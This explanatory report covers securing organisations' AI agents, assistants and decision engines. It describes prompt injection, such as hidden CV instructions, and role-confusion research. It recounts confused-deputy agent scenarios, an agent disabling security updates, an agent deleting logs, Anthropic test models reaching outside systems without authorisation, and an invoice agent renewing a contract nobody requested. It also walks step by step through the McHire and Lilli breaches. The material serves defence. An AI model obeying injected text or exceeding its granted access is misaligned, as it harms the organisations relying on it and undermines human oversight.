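# Securing the AI Systems an Organisation Already Runs: Decision Engines, Assistants and Agents

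## What deployed AI systems are and how they can be attacked

A deployed AI system is an AI system in real use in an organisation, together with the data, accounts and software connected to it. Security work needs this wide definition because most of the harm such a system can do comes through what surrounds the model, such as the files it can open, the payments its account can make and the staff who act on its output.

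A decision engine is a system that scores, ranks, approves, rejects or trades, with little or no human review of each case. Employers use such engines to rank job applications, and a recruiter opens only those near the top. An assistant answers staff questions using the organisation's own files, mail and records. If an employee asks how much notice a supplier contract requires, the assistant finds the contract and replies. An agent chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It might open an incoming invoice, compare it with the purchase order and instruct the accounting system to pay.

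Assistants and agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to read and write language, which developers can connect to data and tools. Some decision engines are older statistical models that turn the fields of a form into a number, while others have an LLM score the whole CV. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition, so product names are a poor guide. An assistant allowed to send e-mail is an agent for security purposes.

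### The parts and their weak points

Paying a single invoice involves nearly every part that these systems share. A supplier's invoice arrives by e-mail. The application puts the text into a request and sends it to an endpoint, a network address where software can send requests to a model or to the application around it. The application also sends the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model before any user input, such as to pay only against a matching purchase order. It then fetches the purchase order and the supplier's contract and adds them to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, lets an assistant answer from company files.

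The model's output then specifies a tool, here the accounting system's payment function. To use it, the application presents an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within a stated scope until the token expires or someone revokes it. The money leaves the account, and a finance clerk sees the payment in a report and, most weeks, assumes it is correct.

Without the payment tool, this system would be roughly an assistant. A hiring engine has a shorter chain, and if it runs on a statistical model, it has configured criteria and cut-off scores instead of a system prompt.

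In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They warn that every component of an agent widens the area open to attack. Most of the weak points below come from their examples and those of the Frontier Model Forum.

| Part | In the three examples | What an attacker or a mistake can do there |
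|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores the CV; writes the answer; picks the next action | An attacker's text steers the output. With no attacker at all, the model can produce a plausible falsehood where its knowledge runs out. |
| System prompt or configured criteria | Job requirements; rules on which files to use; payment rules | An ambiguous rule leads to actions nobody intended. A leaked prompt shows an attacker which rules to work around. |
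| Data and memory | CVs; contracts and mail; invoices and notes from earlier tasks | Outsiders write some of this material and can plant instructions or false facts in it. A falsehood in stored memory goes on affecting later tasks. |
| Tools | Applicant database; file search; payment function | A compromised tool can run hostile code and also return hostile text to the model. An agent may pick a bad tool because its description is persuasive. |
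| Credentials | Accounts and access tokens for each connected service | A thief can act under the system's identity. A token with too wide a scope turns a small error into a large one. |
| People and systems that rely on the output | Recruiter; employee; finance clerk or another agent | A recruiter never opens the wrongly rejected CV. Approvers click through requests unread. Other agents accept a false output as true. |

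A fault in one part of an AI system often causes damage in another. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe a case that starts in document search, which often works by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An eavesdropper who captures the embeddings of users' queries can reconstruct sensitive personal data from them. The user sees only a web page, but the failure arises from the interaction between the page, the embedding model, the database, the retrieval interface and the application's logic, so a test of the language model alone would not find it.

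Much of this will be familiar to security staff. OWASP, a community project whose lists of web security risks are a de facto standard, names ten risks for LLM applications. Singh and colleagues matched all of them except misinformation to entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. For instance, giving an agent too much freedom to act corresponds to missing authorisation and missing authentication.

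The less familiar components of an agent are those whose failures nobody can predict case by case. The Frontier Model Forum puts the model in this class, along with the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and sequence of steps. Fixed rules do work on the environment in which the agent runs and the tools it can reach, and those rules determine how much damage a failure does. Hostile text that achieves little against a tightly enclosed agent could cause data theft if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials.

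A system's blast radius is the harm it can still do, if mistaken or manipulated, after all enforced controls have worked. The main way to reduce it is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. A system with more access than this is over-permissioned.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can cause harm without stealing a password by tricking a program with higher privileges than their own into using those privileges for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

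Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for each task.

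The five countries' agencies, who advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, transfer the pattern to an invented procurement agent:

1. An organisation deploys an agent to handle purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction it grants broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.
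2. Over time other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that forms part of the agent's workflow.
4. Through that tool the attacker sends carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off.
5. Every action runs under the agent's own trusted identity. The logs look legitimate, and detection comes late.

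The agent in this scenario had more permissions than it needed, and it also acted on requests regardless of whose authority was behind them. Narrower permissions solve only part of the problem, as the Tymshare case showed. If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. Similarly, an agent that can only pay invoices can still pay a false one.

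Hardy's solution was for the customer to give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. Customers cannot pass on a permission they lack, so the compiler never has to work out whose authority applies.

### Why a valid login does not show that an action was authorised

Suppose a clerk may approve payments up to £1,000, while the invoice agent's account may pay up to £50,000 (both figures are invented). The clerk asks the agent to pay £20,000. The accounting system checks that the agent's access token is genuine, unexpired and broad enough in scope, then makes the payment, even though nobody with the authority to spend £20,000 has approved it.

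The token identified the calling account and showed that it was allowed to make payments of that size. It did not show who had asked the agent to pay, or whether that person was allowed to make the payment directly. To catch the problem, the accounting system would need to receive the clerk's identity as well as the agent's, and apply the clerk's limit too.

A permission can also become outdated. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's joint scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the stored "allow" decision and calls sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. From there, the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing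 and refunds.

The simplest route of attack is to steal an agent's keys or tokens. The agencies point to credentials that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. The thief then appears to be the trusted agent, and detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss the attack.

An audit log is a protected record of who asked for what, what the system did and what changed. The entry "procurement agent approved payment" records what the system did and what changed, but not who asked for the payment, which is what someone investigating a confused deputy most needs to know.

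### Why an LLM has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Programmers could rebuild Hardy's compiler, an ordinary program, to keep the two authorities apart, but they cannot make that repair inside an LLM. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one. It can be direct, when a user types it in, or indirect, when it sits in a document, web page or e-mail that the system processes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's application that tells an LLM to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that sentence as if the recruiter had written it.

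The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written application runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database can never execute the input. This works because a database engine handles commands and data differently. An LLM receives a recruiter's instruction and a candidate's CV as a single stream of text, and it processes all of it in the same way, by predicting the next fragment from the text so far.

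Developers label each passage in a model's input to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which source a model attributes a passage to. They found that style outweighed the label, so text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even where the label marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and warnings help but "do not create a hard security boundary".

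Models vary in their susceptibility to prompt injection, and they are improving. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection evaluation reported. But a lower attack success rate on known tests does not guarantee that a model will block other attacks. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to assume that some injections will succeed. Ordinary software then has to provide the protection by limiting what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

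### Three sources of harm

An outside attacker has no right to instruct the system and must find a way in through an exposed endpoint, a stolen token, a compromised tool or a document that the system will read. Controls either block entry or limit what the system can do while it handles outsiders' text. David C relays a simple rule for setting those limits: when an LLM processes a party's material, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no access to the payment function.

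An insider can misuse an agent by asking it to do something the insider is not authorised to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. A check on whether this employee may delete logs would have helped, and the agencies also want any request to delete them held until a human approves it. A filter for hostile documents would not have helped, because the request came from a real employee through the proper channel.

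Organisations also should not rely on the model to refuse malicious requests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, the model refused such requests at the lowest rate of those evaluated, although it did well on prompt injection. A model can resist instructions hidden in third-party text and still comply with a user's malicious request, so buyers need evidence on both.

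An agent can cause harm even when there is no adversary. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. Its login is valid, its access was properly granted and the person who set the goal meant well, so stricter identity checks would not prevent the problem. The relevant controls are limits on which actions the agent can take, human approval for actions that are hard to undo, and monitoring of what it does.

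Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar real incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. These were tests rather than office deployments, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, and the connection was an error, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would go wrong. They do show that a sentence in a prompt is a weak control, because telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it. Such incidents can also stay hidden for months. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch of relevant records, and the company discovered an incident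 from January 2026 only after finding that batch in August.

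## Listing the systems, ranking them and naming who is responsible

An organisation cannot limit or switch off an AI system that it does not know it has, so security work starts with an inventory. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. While 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents at work in their organisation, 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, so at least half the sample belonged to both groups. Some of them may have had good reason for confidence by January because they had found the agent months before, but 41% of all respondents had discovered unknown agents more than once. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

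The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on LLM platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by developer-written workflows and office software with built-in automation (40% each). Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that an agent may arrive as a plugin, a feature switched on in an existing product, or a quick script that later gains access to several systems. The purchasing department may never see them.

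### Where to look

Each kind of record shows some systems and misses others, so a search has to combine several.

| Place to look | What turns up there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records and contracts | Products someone paid for; suppliers that use AI in their work for the organisation | Free tools; AI features that arrived later in software already bought |
| Login records and connector grants | Tools that staff open with a work account, and each permission to read mail, files or calendars | Tools that staff open with a personal account |
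| Network traffic and browser records | Connections from company devices to AI endpoints | AI that runs inside a supplier's own service; personal phones |
| Cloud accounts and bills | Models that developers rent, and the projects that use them | Models on a laptop; spending on a personal card |
| Code repositories and automation platforms | Scripts and workflows that call a model | Code that staff keep on their own machines |
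| Administrator settings in existing software | AI features that the supplier or an administrator has switched on | What people use the feature for |
| Staff survey | Purpose, and how far people rely on the output | Whatever people forget or fear to admit |

A connector grant is the permission an employee gives by clicking "allow", for example to link a meeting-notes tool to their calendar. The company's login system records which tool received access and to what, so these records are one of the quickest places to start listing systems.

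The search then goes roughly as follows.

1. Appoint someone to run the inventory, and promise staff that disclosing an unapproved tool carries no penalty. The reason, in the NCSC's *Shadow IT*, the UK agency's advice on unapproved technology, is practical: if an employer punishes one person, colleagues stop talking.
2. Search the records before asking anyone, and define AI widely. The Federal CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) told US agencies to list AI embedded in other software and AI that third parties built or bought for them, and to include a case when in doubt.
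3. Ask each team what it uses and why. A log can show that a tool reads the sales mailbox, but it takes a person to explain that the tool chases late payments.
4. Compare the two lists. A system that appears only in the logs needs an owner, and one that appears only in the survey points to a gap in the logs.
5. Set a deadline for someone to claim each orphan. After that, suspend its access, having first checked whether payroll or anything else depends on it.
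6. Catch new arrivals. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the creation of any agent to trigger a named owner, a stated purpose and a review of permissions.

To strengthen the last step, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend periodically comparing the register with the live agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered. The register then works as a control, because an unregistered agent fails at its first request and its owner will probably ask why.

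### What to record

The entry below is for an invented invoice agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; finance systems manager as technical contact |
| Purpose | Pay invoices that match a purchase order |
| Data it can reach | Supplier mailbox, purchase orders, contracts, payment history |
| Actions it can complete | Payments of up to £50,000 each and £200,000 a day, only to the existing bank accounts of approved suppliers |
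| Accounts, keys and connected tools | One payment account, one mailbox connection |
| Supplier and host | Outside provider runs the model; company servers run the rest |
| Untrusted inputs | Invoices and e-mail from anyone outside the company |
| Next independent check | Clerk reviews the day's payments each working morning |
| Last review and retirement date | 3 November 2026; renew or retire by 30 June 2027 |

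OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The National Law Review describes a draft profile from NIST, the US standards agency, that adds keys, datasets, AI built into other products and a map of how data moves between them. Akto, a vendor of discovery tools, stresses connected tools, which it finds most inventories omit. It also stresses the retirement date, because prototypes reach production and people forget them. A forgotten agent can keep its permissions and keys for years. Only 21% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

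For a decision engine, the "actions" field should describe what happens to people. An entry such as "rejects applicants below 60 points, and no recruiter sees them" lets a reviewer see the risk, while "scores applicants" is too vague.

### Why self-reported lists come out short

New York City has published an inventory every year since a 2021 law required one. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported tools and the other 39, including the departments of Buildings, Finance and Sanitation, reported none.

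On 27 August 2026, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of New York City's AI governance. He found that the city still had no full list of the AI tools its agencies use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and its risk assessments were voluntary or consultative. Smart Cities Dive reports that by April the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations, and that people still disagreed about what counted as AI. The city's technology office replied by pointing to its record number of documented tools, but the list could still be incomplete, because the count can rise through better reporting or wider use of AI.

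The legal definition would leave gaps even if every agency reported perfectly. A tool counts only if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. Most agents that process invoices would fail that test, and so, usually, would an assistant that searches staff files, however many confidential files it could open. The test makes sense for a law about public accountability, but a security team that relied on the list would miss some of the systems with the most access.

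Detailed entries can have the same weakness. In one entry, the city's child welfare agency explains that a tool ranks about 50,000 investigations a year so a quality team can pick about 3,000 for review. The agency also describes the training data and who sees the scores, but the entry has no field for the accounts the tool runs under or the systems it can change.

AI used by outsiders is also easy to leave out of an inventory. The Forum, a local newspaper, citing the 2023 audit, reported that the Department of Buildings let facade inspectors use AI to spot defects without requiring them to disclose it. If that is still the rule, the department's count of zero for 2025 may be correct under the legal test, but the department could not count the inspectors' tools even if it wanted to.

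New York State had similar trouble with its first inventory, in which 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed 19 programs. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared the inventory with contract records and public announcements. The motor vehicle department had listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. Contract records showed two agencies using the same threat-monitoring service, but only one had reported it. The inventory also omitted chatbots in at least seven county social services departments. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, because the state excluded "purely internal" tools and let agencies withhold entries for privacy or safety. It also did not independently validate the entries. A journalist found these omissions from outside the government, and a company can search its own invoices and logs far more easily.

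A legal requirement alone does not fix this. The US government's audit office, the GAO, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 federal agencies for fiscal year 2022. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal law required one every year.

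An organisation can use a method from wildlife counts to estimate how many AI systems its searches have missed. Suppose a staff survey finds 40 systems, a search of the records finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The survey found 20 of the 30 systems in the records, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the systems, the total is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60. The two searches together found 50, so about ten are still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but both tend to miss tools on personal accounts, so the true number is probably higher.

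### Ranking by reach and damage

If an organisation lists 50 systems, someone has to decide which to secure first. OpenAI's guide proposes three measures for comparing agents, and they also work for assistants and decision engines.

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to.
- The effective blast radius is OpenAI's name for the blast radius, the harm left after enforced controls.
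- The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing an agent can finish doing before someone or something independent of it has to decide.

The invoice agent's reachable surface includes the supplier mailbox, the contracts and the payment function. The accounting system blocks payments to unfamiliar bank accounts and caps total payments at £200,000 a day. The agent's effective blast radius is everything it could still do within those limits, including leaking contract terms. Its maximum completed effect in payments is £200,000, because a clerk reviews them every working morning. If the clerk reviewed them only on Fridays, the maximum completed effect would be £1 million, even with the same daily limit.

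The check has to be a real decision. A clerk who skims a report and assumes it is correct does not meet that requirement, and neither does a second AI model that only recommends a pause. OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone for anything that must not happen automatically.

An approval point is a step at which an action waits for someone or something other than the agent to decide whether it goes ahead. It controls only that action. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one without that approval. But it has already read the sensitive records, and they may still leak through another permitted route.

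The table ranks three systems. Every figure is invented, and each maximum completed effect is a worst case in money.

| System | Reachable surface | Maximum completed effect | Share recoverable | Lasting loss | Rank by maximum effect | Rank by lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | One mailbox, 1,200 supplier accounts | £200,000 | 90% | £20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| File assistant | 2 million files | £150,000 | 0% | £150,000 | 2 | 1 |
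| Hiring engine | 40,000 applicant records | £90,000 | 40% | £54,000 | 3 | 2 |

The invoice agent has the largest potential loss before recoveries are counted, but not after. Finance expects to recover 90% of the money because the agent can pay only approved suppliers, most of whom would return an overpayment. The company can't recover any of the file assistant's loss, because a competitor that has seen a leaked bid can't be made to forget it. The hiring engine could wrongly reject 3,000 people between monthly checks, at an assumed cost of £30 each, but the company can reconsider the 40% whose vacancies are still open.

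The ranking is worth testing to see how easily it changes. The invoice agent would rank above the hiring engine if more than 27% of the money were unrecoverable, and above the file assistant if more than 75% were. Letting the agent change suppliers' bank details could by itself move it up the ranking, because the money might then go to a thief. The ban on changing them therefore matters more than a modest cut in the daily limit. Checking the hiring engine weekly instead of monthly would cut its maximum completed effect by about three quarters.

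The calculation understates the harm to rejected applicants, because money measures that harm poorly and the applicants bear most of it themselves. A company that counts only its own costs will rank its hiring engine too low. The table also leaves out likelihood, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to assess alongside impact and reversibility. The "untrusted inputs" field gives a rough guide to likelihood. An outsider would find it much harder to steer the file assistant if it read only policies written by the company's own staff than if it also read incoming mail.

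### The dispute over what agents should do

The five countries' cyber security agencies and OpenAI disagree about how much work to give an agent. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, mainly because nobody can yet test agents well. Small changes in wording can alter a test result, tests capture only part of real conditions, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The agencies say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, and when several share a task, it may be hard to tell which one caused an error. Until testing and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may carry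 less risk.

OpenAI argues for wider autonomy inside enforced limits, partly because controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards less governed tools. Its guide recommends starting with a narrow purpose and narrow access, then widening both as evidence grows that the limits work. Someone must approve the extra authority, and monitoring and recovery must still cover it.

In the guide's example, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI would let routine invoices through and have an independent approval point stop the renewal.

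OpenAI earns more when customers hand more work to agents, and its guide includes no incident rates or trial results. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios. Neither document includes measurements of whether its approach reduces harm.

In practice they overlap a good deal. The agencies also recommend increasing autonomy in stages, and for high-stakes actions they call for human approval as well as agreement between several agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that agents should do only low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, whose work is sensitive. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another of the five countries' agencies, issued interim advice in August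 after several incidents of unsanctioned AI activity. According to CIR Magazine, that advice includes assessing how much autonomy a system needs. The NCSC also shares OpenAI's worry about staff. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* quotes the NCSC's warning that employees will keep adopting unapproved AI where security policies "cannot meet business needs".

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "low-risk" describes. OpenAI judges an agent by the harm left over after controls, so paying invoices could qualify as low-risk if the limits were tight enough. The agencies doubt that anyone can verify the agent's behaviour, which is a reason to judge by the sensitivity of the task. Some limits are easy to verify, however. A payment cap is ordinary software, and a tester can try to exceed it. It is much harder to show that no combination of permitted actions does damage, for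 instance when an agent can both read confidential files and send e-mail. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger for agents with a few capped actions than for those with broad read access and a way to send data out.

Better evidence could settle more of this. OpenAI's position would be stronger if agents inside enforced limits caused no more completed harm per thousand tasks than staff doing the same work, and if red-team tests (authorised attempts to make a system fail as an attacker would) rarely got past those limits even when the testers knew them. Finding fewer unknown agents at employers that offer approved ones would also support it. The agencies' position would be stronger if there were cases where permitted actions combined to cause serious harm, where people approved bad requests without proper scrutiny, or where a supposedly enforced limit was absent. The last has already happened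 in Anthropic's security tests, in which models had an internet connection that their instructions ruled out.

Many organisations do not yet meet OpenAI's condition. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey require human approval, 11% block the action automatically, and 24% only require the action to be logged. An organisation that only logs such actions has no enforced limit and should keep to the agencies' rule. An organisation that has tested its limits and knows what it could recover has a reasonable case for going further, one action at a time.

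### Dividing responsibility with a supplier

OpenAI's guide also sets out who should secure what. When a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier is responsible for the service, the infrastructure and the separation between customers. The customer decides who may start the agent, what data and applications it can reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve. If the supplier's platform stores the access tokens, the supplier must protect them and enforce their scope, but the customer must still choose a narrow scope and check that it works.

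When the customer hosts the agent, the customer is also responsible for the machine, the software that runs the agent and the credentials. The supplier may provide only the model. Prompts, retrieved files and tool results may still go to the model provider, even when the customer hosts the agent in-house.

Applied to particular failures, the division looks like this.

| What went wrong | Supplier hosts the agent | Customer hosts the agent |
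|---|---|---|
| An intruder took over the machine running the agent | Supplier | Customer |
| A thief stole a stored access token | Supplier, if its platform held the token | Customer |
| The token allowed more than the task needed | Customer | Customer |
| A risky payment needed nobody's approval | Customer | Customer |
| The model service exposed data sent to it | Supplier | Supplier |

Mixed arrangements cause the most confusion. For example, an agent in the supplier's cloud may reach company files through a connector on the company's own network. OpenAI says the customer remains responsible for the connector, even though the request came from outside.

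This is a seller's account of where a seller's duties end, but it does not assign responsibility for the model's own errors to anyone in particular. If hostile text in an invoice steers the model into a false payment, the customer bears the result under OpenAI's general principle that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. A practical argument for this is that only the customer knows which payments it meant to allow. But the customer cannot retrain the model and may not know when the supplier changes it.

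A contract can cover some of the gap. The NIST draft, as the National Law Review summarises it, calls for AI-specific terms, continuous monitoring of suppliers and incident plans that include key suppliers. Useful terms would include notice before the model or its tools change, results of prompt injection tests, access to logs and a contact who can stop the agent at night. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it operates, and to ask outside vendors for threat models and past security audits.

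Inside the customer organisation, responsibility can also fall to a department that lacks the expertise to judge the risk. New York State's Labor Department uses Eightfold, a hiring platform whose maker faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. Zou reports that when a state senator asked how the state's IT office was managing such risks, its director replied that the office could help but that the department was "responsible for taking the risk". The state later dropped a rule that had required certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess AI risks jointly with the IT office.

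For each system, the inventory should name a business owner, who decides what the system is for and how much loss is tolerable, and a technical contact, who can revoke its access. If they disagree about whether to keep the system running, the business owner's manager should decide, and the technical contact should be able to suspend it until then.

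## Securing the servers, accounts and databases around the model

Once each system has an owner, the first repairs are usually to ordinary software: login pages, databases, stored keys and forgotten accounts. An attacker who gets in through one of these does not need to manipulate the model. Two of the best-documented cases, involving a hiring chatbot at McDonald's and an assistant at the consultancy McKinsey, were caused by types of fault that existed long before LLMs.

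### McHire: a guessed password and a missing check

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website built by the software company Paradox.ai. A chatbot named Olivia collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, and they describe what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

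Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners. It directed McDonald's staff to the company's central login, but also had a smaller link for Paradox.ai's own team. There they entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.

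The restaurant's staff were all Paradox.ai employees, so the researchers had not yet reached anyone's private data. They applied for one of its test jobs and saw that the site fetched their application using an ID number, roughly 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the site returned a real applicant's name, e-mail address, phone number and address, along with everything the applicant had entered in the forms. It also returned a token that would have let them log in as the applicant.

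Security staff call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The server checked that the caller had logged in but not that the caller was entitled to that particular record. The missing check was arguably a worse fault than the password. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited it. That would include a real restaurant manager whose own password was strong.

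The researchers said they could reach the records of more than 64 million applicants. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai replied that the system held "chat interactions (NOT job applications)", that most of the records contained no personal information, and that the researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. So 64 million is best read as an upper limit on the records exposed. The distinction between chats and applications is less convincing, because applicants applied by chatting, and the records included their answers and how far each application had got.

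Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' report and confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both faults. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019. The company's penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, had missed the flaw in the endpoint.

### Lilli: 22 endpoints without a login

McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, searches more than 100,000 internal documents, and over 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees have used it. In February 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed its attacking agent, which had no credentials, at Lilli. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall reports that the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of model time.

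By CodeWall's account, it went like this.

1. The agent found the documentation for Lilli's endpoints on the open internet. There were more than 200 of them, and 22 accepted requests without a login.
2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. Each search arrived as a set of field names with a value for each. The developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but their code pasted the field names straight into the database command.
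3. The database's error messages repeated those field names back to the caller. The agent made fifteen attempts, learning a little more about the command from each error, until live data came back.
4. The agent combined this with an IDOR flaw, the same kind of fault as McHire's, to read individual employees' search histories.

Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the injection flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which did not find it either. Most such tools test the values a user can enter and ignore the field names, according to *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the case. A login requirement would have kept an outsider without credentials from reaching the flaw, though it would not have fixed it.

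McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability, but its account of the damage differs from CodeWall's. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 sets of system prompts and model settings. McKinsey replied in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

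Both accounts could be true. The sceptical commentary distinguishes between what an attacker could reach, what they opened and what they took. CodeWall's totals mostly count what its agent could reach, and the company published no screenshots or other proof of how many records the agent retrieved. McKinsey's statement covers only access to client information, not what happened to staff data or the system prompts. According to a Financial Times report cited by SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey said the agent had seen only the files' names and that the files themselves were stored separately.

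Each side also has a commercial interest, since CodeWall was looking for customers and McKinsey's business depends on clients trusting it with secrets. Price says McKinsey's security team read and amended his article before it was published, which makes it unlikely that the whole account was invented but does not confirm the totals. A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs it is based on, and McKinsey has not described Lilli's logs.

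### Why writable system prompts are a separate danger

Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database as the chats, and the injection flaw allowed writing to that database as well as reading from it. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts, but an attacker could have done so with a single database command.

Suppose someone had added a sentence telling Lilli to play down debt when it assessed a company. From then on, every consultant who asked about an acquisition would have received altered advice from a tool they trusted. Many monitoring tools look for new software releases or changed files on the server, and this change would have involved neither.

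A system prompt rewritten by an attacker reaches every user, whereas prompt injection through a document usually affects only the conversations in which the model reads that document. The model also has some chance of recognising injected text as hostile. Training it to resist such text does little against a rewritten system prompt, because developers want the model to follow its system prompt.

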